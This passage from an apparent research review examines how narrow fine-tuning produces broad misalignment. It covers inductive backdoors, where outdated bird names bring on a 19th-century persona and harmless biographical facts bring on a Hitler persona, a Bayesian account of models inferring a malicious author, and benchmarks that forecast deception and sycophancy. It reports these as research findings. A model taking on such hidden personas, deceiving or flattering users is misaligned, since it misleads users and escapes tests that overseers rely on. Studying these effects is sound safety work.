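Some of the same researchers found that the training data need not contain anything harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models to give outdated names for bird species. The models then answered unrelated questions as if they were living in the 19th century, for instance describing the telegraph as a recent invention. Fine-tuning on modern bird names did not cause this. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on individually harmless facts that together matched Hitler's biography,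 and it adopted his persona and views. Some of the changed behaviour appeared only in particular contexts, so ordinary tests could miss it.

A filter that examined one example at a time would probably pass a bird's old name or a fact about someone's favourite composer, because the information is in the combination of examples, as it was with the distances to Paris.

### Does inference about an author predict these cases?

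A natural explanation extends the Bayesian theory to the author of the text. On this view, a pretrained model has a prior over kinds of author or assistant, and fine-tuning acts as evidence about which one it should imitate. Suppose that one assistant in 1,000 is malicious and the others are merely careless, and that hidden security flaws are three times as probable from a malicious one. After $n$ flawed examples,

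$$\frac{p(\text{malicious}\mid\text{examples})}{p(\text{careless}\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{1}{999}\times 3^{\,n}$$

so the probability of malice is 42% after six examples and 98% after ten. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant should supply it. The ratio for each example is then 1 instead of 3, and the probability stays at one in 1,000.

The explanation therefore correctly predicts the direction of the control results. A forecaster could also have used it to predict that old bird names might come with other features of the 19th century. Surface statistics don't explain as clearly why a sentence about a security class should change answers to questions about AI and humanity.

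But the calculation depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If careless programmers produced hidden flaws more often than malicious ones do, the formula would predict that the examples make the model less malicious. The formula also does not explain the rate of 20%. After 6,000 examples, an ideal predictor would assign almost all its probability to one of the two assistants. Assuming that even the malicious assistant answers politely 80% of the time would account for the result, but a similar assumption could have accounted for a different rate.

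A further problem is that different hypotheses can fit the same training data. "A person from the 19th century" and "a person who uses old names for birds and is otherwise modern" predict the old bird names equally well, so the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the model's prior. Without a way to measure that prior beforehand, researchers can use the theory to choose which broad changes to test for but not to predict whether they will happen, and most of the theory's explanations of these cases were made after the results were known.

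### Forecasts made before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave more. A forecaster receives a fine-tuning dataset, a description of a model and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It estimates the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase that behaviour. The benchmark has more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour. The final test used datasets that were not available for building the forecasters, and the five most capable models.

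Leading language models were poor at forecasting whether a behaviour would increase when they only read 100 training examples and a description of the problem. Their score was the chance that they gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the behaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour scored 0.448.

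A more structured method reached 0.801. It combined four pieces of information in a simple statistical model:

- how often this type of misbehaviour had increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards it, as judged by a language model that inspects the data
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards any of the 16 types
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way before fine-tuning

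This is evidence that the effects of fine-tuning are partly predictable from the data. The dataset also explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the type of misbehaviour. Most of the forecast came from the third item, which fits the idea that fine-tuning shifts a general persona. But the second and third items are closely related, so their separate weights are weak evidence for that idea.

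The accuracy is still modest. On a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, the method was right 69.7% of the time. On the ordinary test set, where about 22% of cases were increases, its average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting a 22% chance of an increase. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and the study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from real training data, the models usually did better on such questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

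The method also had to learn from the results of many earlier fine-tuning runs. Those results provided information about how this kind of learner tends to generalise, which a reader of the data lacks (see the last row of the table of readings). This information is not a theory of the bias, and it may not hold for a different kind of training.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more exact regularity in how far a behaviour spreads. They fine-tuned five models from different families on, for example, unsafe medical advice, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on medicine and on other subjects. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is the rate in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another subject, then approximately

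$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})=\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject 31% of the time. At 84% in medicine, the other rate would be 54%.

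For each pair of subjects, points from all five models lay close to one line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along that line, so these settings reduced the spread of the behaviour mainly by weakening what the model learned. A line fitted to four models typically explained 67% of the variance in the fifth model's results for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. However, the formula uses the rate in the training subject after fine-tuning, so it cannot make forecasts from the data alone.

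One of their experiments shows most directly that the training data are not enough to predict how far a behaviour spreads. They restricted fine-tuning to three neighbouring layers of a model and varied which three. Training the last three layers on unsafe advice gave a flatter line than training the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. Once a model had learned the unsafe behaviour well, the behaviour spread less to other subjects when the late layers were trained, even though the examples were the same. A theory based only on the evidence in the examples and a prior over authors cannot explain this difference. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference.

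The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's state beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that a model's activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning can be used to predict how aligned its answers to those questions will be afterwards. The explanation by hidden authors needs a prior measured in advance, and these activations come closer to providing one. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of training that changed a model's default persona made later fine-tuning under other personas generalise more broadly. The OLMo3 checkpoints that reacted differently to the same insecure code also suggest that earlier training affects the result. A forecaster would therefore need to know what a model had learned before it saw the new data, and in what order.
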